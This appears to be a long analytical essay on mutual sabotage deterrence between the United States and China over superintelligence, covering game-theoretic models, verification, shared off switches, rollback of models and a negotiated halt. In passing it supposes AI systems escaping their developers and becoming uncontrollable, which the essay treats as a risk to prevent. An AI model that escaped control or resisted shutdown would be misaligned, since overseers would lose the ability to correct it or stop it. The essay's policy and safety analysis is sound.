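Hendrycks and colleagues propose an agreement to leave data centres unfortified, which would keep better defences from weakening the threat of sabotage. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

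For now, construction times favour such an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried data centre takes three to five times longer to build than an ordinary one. If an ordinary one took two years, a buried one would take six to ten, giving rivals years to notice the digging and object to it. The defender of the proposal who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay thought a state could enforce this part of the regime alone, by threatening to attack any large underground data centre under construction. Other parts would need states' consent. For example, if new methods made it practical to train models on scattered chips, states would have to agree to keep their chips concentrated.

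Leaving data centres physically exposed also compromises security less than leaving networks open. Criminal gangs gain nothing from a data centre being above ground, so states could protect their networks and still leave their buildings vulnerable to each other. But this would remove the milder cyberattacks from the escalation ladder and leave mainly physical strikes, which carry a greater risk of war.

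The Gulf strikes gave owners of data centres a reason to protect them unrelated to superintelligence. An American promise to China not to harden data centres would also leave them exposed to Iran. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended over a similar problem when the United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states, which were not parties to the treaty.

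Frelinger and Mueller propose the opposite course, a more resilient AI industry, which is also meant to avoid disrupting American technological progress. This has an advantage for a government that expects defences to win in the end, because it doesn't depend on a rival's promise. It also means giving up sabotage as a way to slow a race.

### Shared means of shutdown

States could build an agreed way to shut a site down into the site itself, instead of leaving it open to attack. Barnett and Scher ask how countries could establish the ability to sabotage each other "in a coordinated fashion", and look for an acceptable version of placing bombs under each other's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention "joint off-switches".

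This would improve the stability condition in a way that better spying can't, because it could cut the disruption stage from a month to almost nothing. The state would also know beforehand that the measure worked, and neither side would have to hoard secret methods that might fail or become outdated. A shutdown would do less damage than a strike and kill nobody, so leaders might decide on it sooner. If the decision took one month instead of two, and disruption took a few days, the state in the example would respond to the recursion in a little over three months, which would be soon enough.

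A government hosting a data centre would still control the site, so it could remove or disable the switch if it decided to break out. Inspectors would therefore need to treat any interference with the switch as a warning. That alone might be valuable, because tampering with an agreed device is a much clearer act than speeding up AI research. The holder of the switch could also abuse it. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, either government could threaten to turn off the other's commercial AI services, and both would know this when asked to sign. Requiring a joint decision to use the switch would prevent such abuse, but would also let the offender veto its own shutdown.

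### Dismantling chips, factories and data centres

A state can also slow breakout without changing its own response time. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could dismantle AI data centres and the factories that make chips. A state that starts further back has to complete more steps before it can threaten anyone.

| What the state still has | What it must do to break out |
|---|---|
| Frontier models and large data centres | Put the models in charge of research |
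| Large data centres and weaker models | Train new models first |
| Chips but no large data centres | Gather the chips and train |
| Chip factories but few chips | Make chips, build data centres and train |
| None of these | Rebuild the factories as well |

The number of chips matters as well as their location. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, training a model that requires 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 12 days with 100,000 chips, 116 days with 10,000, and more than three years with 1,000. A state that gave up 99% of its 100,000 chips would therefore give its rivals years to respond to a breakout that they could otherwise hardly notice in time.

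Better methods would shorten that time again. If the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of 20 each year, the rate that MIRI's study of algorithmic progress forecast for 2026, then a year later the state could train the same model on its remaining 1,000 chips in about two months. Dismantling hardware causes a long delay only if states also slow the research that makes hardware more productive, or keep reducing the number of chips.

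Barnett and Scher cite two precedents. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited their fleets and destroyed existing ships, and the START treaties later reduced American and Russian nuclear forces. Both show that rivals sometimes agree to destroy expensive weapons. Like data centres but unlike algorithms, warships and missile launchers are large and easy to count.

The naval treaty also shows how hard it is to agree on shares. It allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States and Britain, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The United States has far more AI computing power than China. If both dismantled the same proportion, China would accept permanent inferiority, while an equal ceiling would erase most of the US lead. AI chips, unlike battleships, also earn money, so their owners would lose a large source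 of income as well as a weapon.

### Rolling back AI systems

Dismantling hardware may not be enough once AI systems can do AI research. Barnett and Scher warn that breakout times may then be very short even for a state with limited computing power, because its AI systems could look for ways to do more with the chips it has. States might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones.

When they wrote this in May 2025, such systems were hypothetical. By late 2026, Anthropic's models had probably caused most of the increase in the company's pace, although people still directed the research. Governments that wanted a rollback would have to decide which models were too capable, which is hard for the same reason that a red line is hard to draw, because capability increases gradually. Each side would also have to delete its most valuable software, which many businesses already relied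 on.

Barnett and Scher think it would be difficult to verify that a state had deleted a model. Inspectors can watch a machine being taken apart, but they can't confirm that the last copy of a file is gone, because they don't know how many copies exist. Dean estimated that a frontier model in December 2026 would take up about eight terabytes, which fits on a few portable drives. If the developer had published a model for anyone to download, no government could recall it.

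Deleting a model also leaves intact the knowledge of how to build it. Dean expected about 2,000 employees of the leading American company to have broad access to its research secrets by the end of 2026, and thought they could probably reproduce important secrets from memory. A state that had deleted its models would then need only chips and time to retrain them.

Rollback is therefore much safer when combined with limits on chips. A state that hid a copy of a powerful model would still need many chips to make it do the work of thousands of researchers, and inspectors can look for chips. The fewer chips each side kept, the less useful a hidden copy would be. But a small cluster could run some copies in secret, and if the model was good enough at improving algorithms, it could gradually make up for the missing hardware.

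## Whether states would carry out the threat and heed it

A state that can disrupt a rival's AI project may still decide not to. Even if it would go ahead, the threat deters the rival only if the rival expects the attack and has more to lose than to gain by racing.

### The calculation for a state tempted to race

Suppose a government is deciding whether to race for superintelligence. It gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *C* if a rival sabotages the project, and the probability of effective sabotage is *p*. If holding back counts as zero, the expected value of racing is

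(1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*

Racing does not pay when this is negative, which happens when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

The formula also applies outside AI. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), which models how an alliance's voting rules affect deterrence, has the same threshold for a state that is thinking of attacking the alliance.

Suppose a state would gain 100 units from racing successfully. If sabotage destroys only its project, a loss of, say, 10 units, racing is worthwhile on average unless the chance of effective sabotage exceeds 100/110, or about 91%. If wider punishment raises the loss to 100 units, the threshold falls to 50%, and at a loss of 900 it falls to 10%.

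A 91% chance is hard to reach, because the rival has to notice the project, decide to attack it and succeed. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 60% and 70%, the chance of all three is about 34%. Racing is then worthwhile unless the loss is at least about twice the gain. Losing the project alone could hardly be that bad, so the threat would have to include other harm.

This calculation also overstates the threat's deterrent effect, because it treats a sabotaged project as worthless. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay the project. If a delayed project keeps a share *s* of its value, the state still gets *sG* − *C* after an attack, so racing is worthwhile even when sabotage is certain, unless *C* is greater than *sG*. If the delay left 80% of the prize, the attack would have to do more than 80 units of other damage to deter the state. This arithmetic underlies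 Abecassis's view that MAIM would come to depend on punishment.

How much of its advantage a delayed state keeps depends on how close its rival is. Wildeford and Delaney put the American lead over China at about six months in 2025, so a delay of that length could have erased it. The same delay would achieve much less against a state that is years ahead.

A state is harder to deter if it fears domination by a rival. Suppose a state that holds back, or whose project fails, has a 50% chance of being dominated, and that it values this loss at 1,000. Success then also saves it from an expected loss of 500, which raises the gain from success from 100 to 600. If sabotage causes a loss of 100, the probability of sabotage needed to deter the state rises from 50% to 86%. A threat works much better on a government that believes nobody else is racing.

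### Risk aversion, private firms and ambition

Abecassis thinks a cautious leadership might hold back even when the expected value favours racing, to avoid losing a huge investment or setting off an escalation. If leaders weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the threshold in the example with a loss of 100 drops from 50% to 33%. He adds that superintelligence is so unlike anything before it that fear or ambition might lead governments to take risks they would normally refuse. Uncertainty could make them careful, or lead them to assume the worst about a rival and act first.

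Private companies do most of the racing, so a government that wants to hold back has to restrain its own industry. Abecassis suspects that leaders would let the firms continue for fear of spoiling their country's chance of winning. A company would lose its data centre in an attack, but most of the harm from wider punishment would fall on everyone else in the country. Deterrence therefore depends on the government responding to the threat by restraining the companies. Delaney expects the American government to take a more active role if China starts attacking, but by then deterrence would already have failed.

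A state that is content with the present balance of power can protect its position by holding back. Abecassis doubts that either China or the United States is content. China openly aims to match or surpass the United States through science and technology, and the United States may want to use AI to defend Western values against a rising China. He therefore considers the regime highly unstable.

### Whether mutual restraint can be an equilibrium

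In March 2025, a LessWrong post called the pull of an enormous prize the "Jackpot Jinx". It claimed that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own. The post assigned an infinite payoff to winning the race and concluded that racing beats moderate development whatever the rival does.

That conclusion contradicts the claim. If racing is always the better choice, then both states racing is a Nash equilibrium, though a bad one. John Nash proved that any game with a finite number of players and choices, and finite payoffs, has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. The post's argument supports only the conclusion that mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, which follows from the infinite payoff. If the prize is infinite, any chance of winning justifies any risk, so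 no threat could deter anyone.

With finite payoffs, the result depends on the size of the punishment. Suppose success is worth 100, domination by the rival is worth −300, and sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping whatever projects are under way. If both states race and sabotage fails, each is equally likely to win. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the attacker loses nothing by carrying out sabotage.

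| Loss from sabotage | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | −120 | −46 | Both race |
| 100 | −20 | −120 | −100 | Both hold back, or both race |
| 200 | −80 | −120 | −160 | Both hold back |

Each state gets zero if both hold back. If a state loses only 10 from being sabotaged, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If it loses 200, it does better by holding back. At a loss of 100, a state does best by matching its rival, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Mutual restraint can therefore hold at losses of 100 and 200, both of which meet the condition *p* > *G*/(*G* + *C*).

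The post's worry remains in a weaker form. If winning the race were worth 10,000 to a state and being sabotaged meant losing 200, the state could expect to gain by racing unless the chance of effective sabotage was above 98%.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models a contest between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. New "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the competition worse, while accumulating dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

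Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled the effect of those dangers without sabotage. Two states choose between pausing and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear the catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear a rival's victory more, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these cases, either outcome is stable, as in the middle row of the table. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

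In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a state's decision, because waiting doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about what the rival will do. Fear of an uncontrolled AI is a reason to hold back only if the rival might pause too.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

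The table leaves out the risk of retaliation against the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility, because a rival can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that risk before attacking American AI projects, and a missile strike on a data centre would carry a greater risk.

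Suppose China believes that an attack would cut its chance of being dominated from 30% to 10% but carry a 5% chance of nuclear war. China should then attack only if it considers nuclear war less than four times as bad as domination. If the chance of war is 20%, it should attack only if it considers domination worse than nuclear war. So an American promise to retaliate, by raising the chance of war, makes the Chinese threat less believable, even if China is certain about what superintelligence would do.

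Delaney expects China to be especially reluctant to use long-range missiles against data centres, because it does not seem able to launch a long-range strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American commanders might see the missiles coming and respond as though they carried nuclear warheads.

Another obstacle is the habit of treating AI development as normal business, which Wildeford and Delaney call status quo bias. Governments now see training a model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, they would have to start treating a large training run as something close to an act of war. A reader commenting on Delaney's post recalled the mathematician John von Neumann's advice to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. The reader thought the logic might have been sound, but said it was too far outside accepted opinion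 for American leaders to consider.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, while sabotage is self-defence. They also say that intelligence agencies hardly need an excuse to spy on rival AI projects, or military cyber units to prepare attacks on data centres. This is convincing for spying and cyberattacks, which governments already carry out, but less so for missile strikes, which would require national leaders to risk war.

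The reader who commented on Delaney's post put the chance of Chinese sabotage on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder at about 95%, and the chance of direct strikes at about 20%. By these estimates, states are much more likely to make attacks that do the victim little harm than attacks that do a lot. Even if a strike always worked, a 20% chance of one would deter a state only if the punishment was more than four times the gain from racing.

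An escalation ladder reduces this problem, because a state that has already carried out small attacks is easier to believe when it threatens larger ones. Delaney thinks this could help China in particular, whose many "final warnings" have often come to nothing. But Delaney also expected the United States to answer cyberattacks with cyberattacks, as a convenient alternative to war. The two states might then sabotage each other for years without either one escalating or giving up. Mazarr does not find the basic threat credible, because he doubts that either country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

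### Common knowledge

Deterrence also depends on what each state believes about the other's beliefs. Mowshowitz argued that the beliefs MAIM requires of each state have to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

If China is ready to attack but the United States does not believe it, the United States races and China attacks. Mowshowitz called disbelief in a real threat a central failure mode. A state could also make the opposite mistake and sabotage a rival because it wrongly expects a bid for dominance. Mowshowitz thought leaders would be tempted to avoid the problem by pretending that nothing was happening or that it was unimportant.

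His example of North Korea is discouraging, because nobody stopped its weapons programme even though a nuclear test is far easier to recognise than a dangerous AI project. North Korea was also much weaker than the states that opposed it, so a threat against it was more credible than a threat between equals would be. Mowshowitz thought the record of preemptive war was even worse, since states had failed to act when they should have and had acted when they didn't need to.

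Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to understand the stakes. They say many American national security analysts already do, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. One of Delaney's readers was doubtful about China, describing its senior leaders as older party officials who would find the idea outlandish. Chinese technology firms could also keep assuring those leaders that China was only slightly behind.

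By late 2026 there was some evidence on this question. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that in November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Later that week, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the governments had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

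This makes it more plausible that each government knows the other is thinking about the danger, but it does not show that either would use force. The *Qiushi* article warned about AI escaping human control, not about American domination, and it did not call for slowing down. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. American officials' talk of "superintelligence" is also weak evidence, because the Trump administration uses the word for AI in general.

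### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's three-step forecast combines these doubts. His estimates of 70%, 60% and 60% multiply to about 25%, and the table shows how this figure changes if an estimate is ten points lower or higher.

| Estimate changed | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power | 22% | 29% |
| Its attacks cause a six-month delay | 21% | 29% |
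| The United States backs down | 21% | 29% |
| All three | 15% | 39% |

No single change of this size makes much difference. All three estimates would have to be close to 80% for the outcome to have about a 50% chance.

Delaney describes his premises as "largely independent" before multiplying his figures, but multiplying them does not require independence. His second and third figures are already conditional on the earlier steps, and the probability of a chain of events is the product of such conditional probabilities. The reader with the 95% estimate worried that the premises were highly correlated. Correlation would be a reason to change the conditional estimates, but multiplying them would still be correct.

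That reader's figures were 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60% for low-level sabotage. The same multiplication with the 20% figure for direct strikes gives about 13%, though the reader wrote 17%. These estimates differ from Delaney's 25% partly because they count different things, since a campaign of cyberattacks might never cause a six-month delay.

Delaney's figures also give the chances of the other outcomes.

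| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but its attacks do not cause a six-month delay, or it makes none | 28% |
| The attacks cause the delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| The attacks cause the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The United States gives way in three out of five cases. Some of the remaining cases could lead to a major war, while in others the United States might carry on in underground data centres.

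Delaney gives several reasons to expect the United States to back down if China threatened it. American voters care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and the United States could achieve most of its aims in a future it shared with China. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI work. The American government could present the slowdown as a response to its own safety worries. However, a president who appeared to give in to blackmail might suffer politically at home.

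### Deterrence without an attack

Delaney's 25% forecast leaves out the case in which deterrence works best, where the United States expects Chinese attacks and so never starts to race. His second premise holds only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and it would be false in this case because China would have nothing to attack.

Delaney recognizes that the threat of an attack could be enough to deter a state. He writes that if the American government thought China would probably attack and that it would itself back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not visibly. His conclusion covers threats as well as attacks, but his probability covers only attacks. Barnett and Scher define their Threat of Sabotage more broadly, to include states that avoid provocative AI work because of the threat alone.

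The missing cases would mostly fall in the 28% where China fears losing its power but causes no long delay. If the threat alone held the United States back in a quarter of these cases, the chance that MAIM slows American AI would rise from 25% to 32%. The chance would be 39% if the threat did so in half of them, and only 53% even if it did so in all of them.

Successful deterrence would be hard to recognise afterwards. A government may hold back from a race because it fears sabotage, because its companies have run out of money or chips, or because it never intended to race.

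### Three scenarios

Delaney compares three scenarios to judge whether the standoff is desirable. In one, the standoff escalates to a nuclear war between the United States and China. In another, it succeeds, and the two countries negotiate a long joint slowdown. In the third, China doesn't sabotage American AI, and the United States races to superintelligence alone.

He values each of the last two as the chance of solving alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) times the value of the future that follows. A joint slowdown gives researchers more time for alignment but leads to a future shared with China. Suppose an American values a future dominated by the United States at 1, a shared future at 0.8, and a nuclear war or a failure of alignment at zero. The next table compares the two under invented assumptions about how hard alignment is.

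| Alignment | Chance of solving it in a race | Chance after a joint slowdown | Value of a race | Value of a successful standoff | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.76 | None |
| Moderate | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 22% |
| Hard | 5% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.32 | 84% |

The last column shows the risk of war above which the race is better than the standoff. If alignment is easy, this person prefers the race even if the standoff carries no risk of war, but if alignment is hard, they should accept a very high risk of war to slow AI down. Someone who values a shared future as highly as an American one would accept more risk in every row, and someone who thinks a nuclear war would damage the whole long-term future would accept less.

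The last row helps explain why many researchers who think alignment is very hard, including those at MIRI, take an enforced slowdown seriously despite its dangers.

### Opposite policies

Depending on whether a person prefers the standoff or an American race, Delaney's recommendations pull in opposite directions.

| Matter | If one prefers the standoff | If one prefers an American race |
|---|---|---|
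| Data centres | Build them in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people | Harden them in advance and invest in distributed training |
| Chinese beliefs | Make China more aware of the dangers of a race | Convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it |
| Attacks | Prepare plans for halting a rival's project | Commit to severe retaliation against sabotage |

He also thinks that anyone who strongly dislikes the idea of China controlling a large part of the future has a reason to favour the promise of retaliation, whatever they think of racing.

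The row on Chinese beliefs is about the first step of his forecast. Supporters of the standoff want China to be afraid enough to act, while supporters of the race want to reassure it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could provide that reassurance by credibly promising not to "trample" its rivals, meaning threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so.

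A public promise of restraint would be a weak guarantee, because the gains from breaking it could far exceed the damage to a government's reputation. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. Intentions can also change, since later leaders may want different things and power may change the leaders who gain it. Delaney similarly objects that the international pressure that normally holds states to their promises would not work on a state that nobody could resist. He suggests that the United States could instruct its AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build systems without that rule, but he doubts it would restrict itself that much.

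Patell and Guest are more hopeful when a rival is uncertain. To fear trampling, China has to believe that superintelligence can bring overwhelming power, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it against China. If China gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of trampling is 12.5%. A partly convincing U.S. promise that lowered the last probability to 20% would lower the total to 5%, which might be enough to make a war not worth starting. The promise also doesn't need to last forever if China expects to catch up.

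This is a real alternative to Hendrycks and Khoja's assumption that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, but it addresses only the fear of domination. A promise of American good intentions would not reassure a Chinese government that mainly feared an uncontrolled AI.

### Measures that serve both sides

Besides research on verification, Delaney recommends research on alignment and on making AI systems more robust, which would be useful whichever outcome a person prefers. It would shorten the time a pause had to last and, in a race without a pause, improve the odds that the winner kept control.

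The other measure is to make the American government more aware of the risks of AI, so that it monitors and regulates domestic research more closely. This would help with the problem of private firms, because a government must know what its companies are doing before it can restrain them in response to a threat. A government that wanted to win the race would also need to know this, to tell whether its companies were about to lose control of their AI systems.

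## From a standoff to a negotiated halt

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary arrangement on the way toward a regime that is easier to verify. Barnett and Scher examined this transition more closely in their research agenda for MIRI. They want it to lead to a Halt, an internationally agreed stop to frontier AI development until it can resume safely.

### The ratings of the four scenarios

Barnett and Scher describe four futures in their agenda: Light-Touch, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone; US National Project, an American race to superintelligence; Threat of Sabotage, which includes MAIM; and Off Switch and Halt, which they favour.

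They rated each future for the danger of losing control of AI, misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and "bad lock-in", where the world gets stuck under something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
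| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The standoff and the halt differ only in their ratings for war and loss of control. The standoff also has a worse rating for war than Light-Touch, so someone who cared only about avoiding war might prefer to leave things as they were. Barnett and Scher do not expect Light-Touch to last, because they think governments will step in once AI affects their security. They also think losing control of a superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, whereas survivors might recover from a war.

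The ratings are rough judgements that follow mainly from how Barnett and Scher describe each future, and the low ratings apply to a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a drawback, but this does not raise any of the risk ratings. A government would also have to consider that if talks failed after it had given up its means of sabotage, it might face a race it could no longer slow down.

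Barnett and Scher reduce this problem by asking for less at first. They want governments to build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Building one does not commit anyone to using it. The same monitoring and enforcement would help against terrorists and rogue AI systems, so Barnett and Scher hope for support from people who doubt that AI could cause extinction.

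### Why a stable standoff would not be enough

Barnett and Scher point out that two states could stop fearing each other and still race to superintelligence for profit. Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival out of fear, so the threat of sabotage would then lose its force. They think such a race would probably be safer than an arms race, but it could still produce a system that nobody controlled.

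Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that loss of control is itself a reason for sabotage, but this argument holds only if governments believe the danger is real. If two rival governments each trust their own developers' assurances, neither has a reason to interfere with the other.

Fear of domination also depends on one state pulling ahead. If AI progress sped up tenfold in both countries at once, neither would gain on the other, so neither would feel threatened. But alignment researchers would have one year instead of ten to prepare for a decade's worth of progress, unless AI sped up their work by the same amount. The balance of power could be stable while both countries approached a system they could not control.

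### How mutual threats could become an Off Switch

The standoff is stable only while states can detect and stop dangerous work within a rival's breakout time. According to Barnett and Scher, the measures that would keep it stable also make it look more and more like an Off Switch. They do not put the measures in order, but one plausible sequence is as follows.

Each state begins by relying on spies and prepared cyberattacks. Spies miss things, so the two states agree to declare their data centres and admit inspectors. Inspectors might still find a violation too late, so both sides dismantle some chips or factories to lengthen breakout times. Sabotage might fail or start a war, so they install agreed means of shutting down each other's sites. Each state can now see what the other is doing and stop it without an attack.

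| Matter | Standoff | Off Switch |
|---|---|---|
| How states learn of dangerous work | Spying | Agreed monitoring |
| How they stop it | Sabotage | Agreed shutdown |
| Who decides | Each state alone | An authority that the states recognise |
| Whose work they stop | The rival's | Everyone's, including their own |

The first row has a Cold War precedent. In the arms control agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites to check each other's missiles, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Both had already been spying from orbit, and the agreements made the spying legitimate. But this came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and states under MAIM might have only a few years to reach a similar agreement. The 1972 agreements also left both sides with large arsenals, so they are a better precedent for a managed rivalry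 than for a halt.

The hardest change is in the last row. A state in a standoff wants the power to stop its rival. To join an Off Switch, it must also let others stop its own work, perhaps when it is ahead and believes its systems are safe. Better monitoring makes this less dangerous but does not give the state a reason to agree.

States would also have to choose who controls the switch. Barnett and Scher mention the American government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possibilities. The authority has to act in time, but a false alarm could do harm, so they suggest several levels of response that would stop different activities for different lengths of time. They accept that someone might abuse the switch for authoritarian ends, but they think the danger is smaller if many countries build it together under equal rules than if the winner of a race imposes it on everyone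 else.

Barnett and Scher note that an agreement could also decay back into a Threat of Sabotage if one side caught the other cheating. States that expect this may want to keep their means of sabotage throughout negotiations, which makes it harder to convince a rival that they intend to stop using them.

### The stages of a halt

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into stages. If the halt begins with an emergency, such as an AI system escaping its developer, governments first have to contain the emergency. A short-term pause of months or years then gives them time to build the institutions for a long-term moratorium, which could last decades or even centuries.

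The United States might pause first. This would allow time for negotiation and show China that Washington was willing to make sacrifices for safety. The length of that time would depend on the American lead. In 2025 the lead was six months, so China could have caught up in about that time. With a smaller lead, the two countries would have to pause together, as they would under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

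A moratorium also has to survive changes of government. Barnett and Scher say it would need to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 under a new president. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as examples of the world giving up harmful technologies. They admit that neither is a close match, because most technologies that states have agreed to give up offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful up to the point where its development has to stop.

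During the halt, researchers could still apply narrow AI systems to problems in fields such as biology and medicine, and the list of permitted activities would grow as they came to understand AI better. An international project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might slowly develop more advanced systems under close supervision. Governments could lift the halt once there was justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher expect it to take years or decades to reach that point, and say that the field does not yet have even a theoretical roadmap for doing so.

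### Managed recursion or proof of safety

Hendrycks and colleagues end their paper with the hope that countries grow rich from AI, that their prosperity gives them more reason to cooperate, and that relations between the great powers improve. Deterrence would prevent a reckless intelligence recursion in the meantime, so that states could carry out a slow one under international supervision once relations are calmer. They would accept little risk, agree on how to share the benefits, and eventually build a superintelligence.

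This is closer to the CERN-like project than the dispute over MAIM might suggest. Both camps reject an unrestrained race and think an agreement would fail without monitoring and enforcement. Both can also imagine humanity one day building superintelligence jointly and without hurry. They disagree about what has to stop in the meantime and what would justify going ahead.

| Question | Managed recursion | Halt |
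|---|---|---|
| What has to stop | Bids for dominance, above all an unsupervised recursion | Frontier AI development in general |
| What holds states back | Threats of sabotage, later supported by verification | An agreement with monitoring and enforcement |
| How long the delay lasts | Some years, until states have a better regime | As long as safety research takes, possibly decades |
| What would justify superintelligence | International supervision, low risk and shared benefits | Justified confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe |

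The practical difference is clearest when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose that after ten years of good relations, most experts put the chance of losing control during a supervised recursion at 2%, but nobody can explain how the systems form their goals. Supervisors with a low tolerance for risk might decide that 2% was low enough, especially if they expected superintelligence to cure diseases. Barnett and Scher would probably want to wait, because such an estimate doesn't provide the understanding they ask for.

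Hendrycks and Khoja call the standoff's tools, such as transparency and verification, "the scaffolding" for agreements that states can enforce. They argue that states will not rush to set up verification without a strong reason, and that a standoff gives them one. Their argument about the tools is convincing, and Barnett and Scher would also use many of them. But the tools do not determine the terms of the agreement. Inspectors who can count chips could enforce a ban on large training runs, or merely make sure that both sides' AI progressed at about the same speed. Frightened governments might prefer equal progress, since it would remove the fear of domination without their giving up any of AI's benefits.

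### Promises and shared benefits

Barnett and Scher suggest that credible promises of non-aggression and a share in the benefits of AI could move states from a standoff to an Off Switch.

A state that accepts a halt gives up its hope of using superintelligence to protect itself, so it needs to know that its rival will not exploit the pause. A promise of non-aggression could help, but on its own it might make matters worse, because it removes the military reason to stop while leaving the economic reason to race. It is therefore more useful as part of an agreement that also limits AI development than as a substitute for such limits.

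Sharing the benefits of AI would compensate states for the growth they gave up. The benefits could come from existing AI systems, so sharing them wouldn't require building more powerful ones. In a US National Project, the United States might promise to share its gains to placate other countries, and Barnett and Scher ask what those countries could do if it broke that promise. A state with sole control of superintelligence would have little to fear from them. Under a halt, the participants would be more equal, so a country that broke its promise would risk losing the others' cooperation.

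### Warning shots

Governments might not negotiate a halt until something frightened them. Researchers use the term "warning shot" for an event that alerts people to a greater danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from MIRI, describes two ways rivals might reach an agreement. In one, they see that AI will transform their economies and armed forces, and they limit new training runs to reduce the pressure to race. In the other, countries have to shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy, and they recognise the incident as a sign of worse to come.

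In August 2026, MIRI published a more pessimistic study, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*. Under its framework, an effective warning shot has to be likely and come early enough for people to react. It also has to be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI and respond by wanting less AI development rather than more, and a workable policy has to be ready to adopt. The study considers several candidates and concludes that there may well be no event that would produce an adequate response.

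A pandemic that someone created with AI would be shocking, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, just as scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from. Such a pandemic would probably also increase demand for AI to help find treatments. Cyberattacks are easier to attribute, and some have disrupted daily life. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, led to shortages and panic buying. But people are getting used to cyberattacks, and the usual response is to use more AI for defence.

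If a foreign state carried out the attack, the public would be angry at that state rather than the technology. This is a serious problem for MAIM because it relies on threats of attack by a foreign state. The study leaves great-power conflict over AI to future work, but its criteria suggest how people might react to some events in a standoff.

| Event | Would the public notice? | Likely target of blame | Likely demand |
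|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of a training run | No | Nobody, or faulty equipment | None |
| Missile strike on a data centre | Yes | The attacking state | Protection and retaliation |
| Escaped AI that two rivals have to shut down together | Probably | AI developers | Limits on AI, or better defences against it |

Leaders may react differently from the public. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. A confrontation over a data centre could similarly push Washington and Beijing into talks. But the superpowers feared war with each other, and they took steps to avoid it while continuing to enlarge their arsenals. Leaders frightened by a clash over AI might likewise settle for a hotline and an agreement not to attack each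 other's data centres, which would let the AI race continue.

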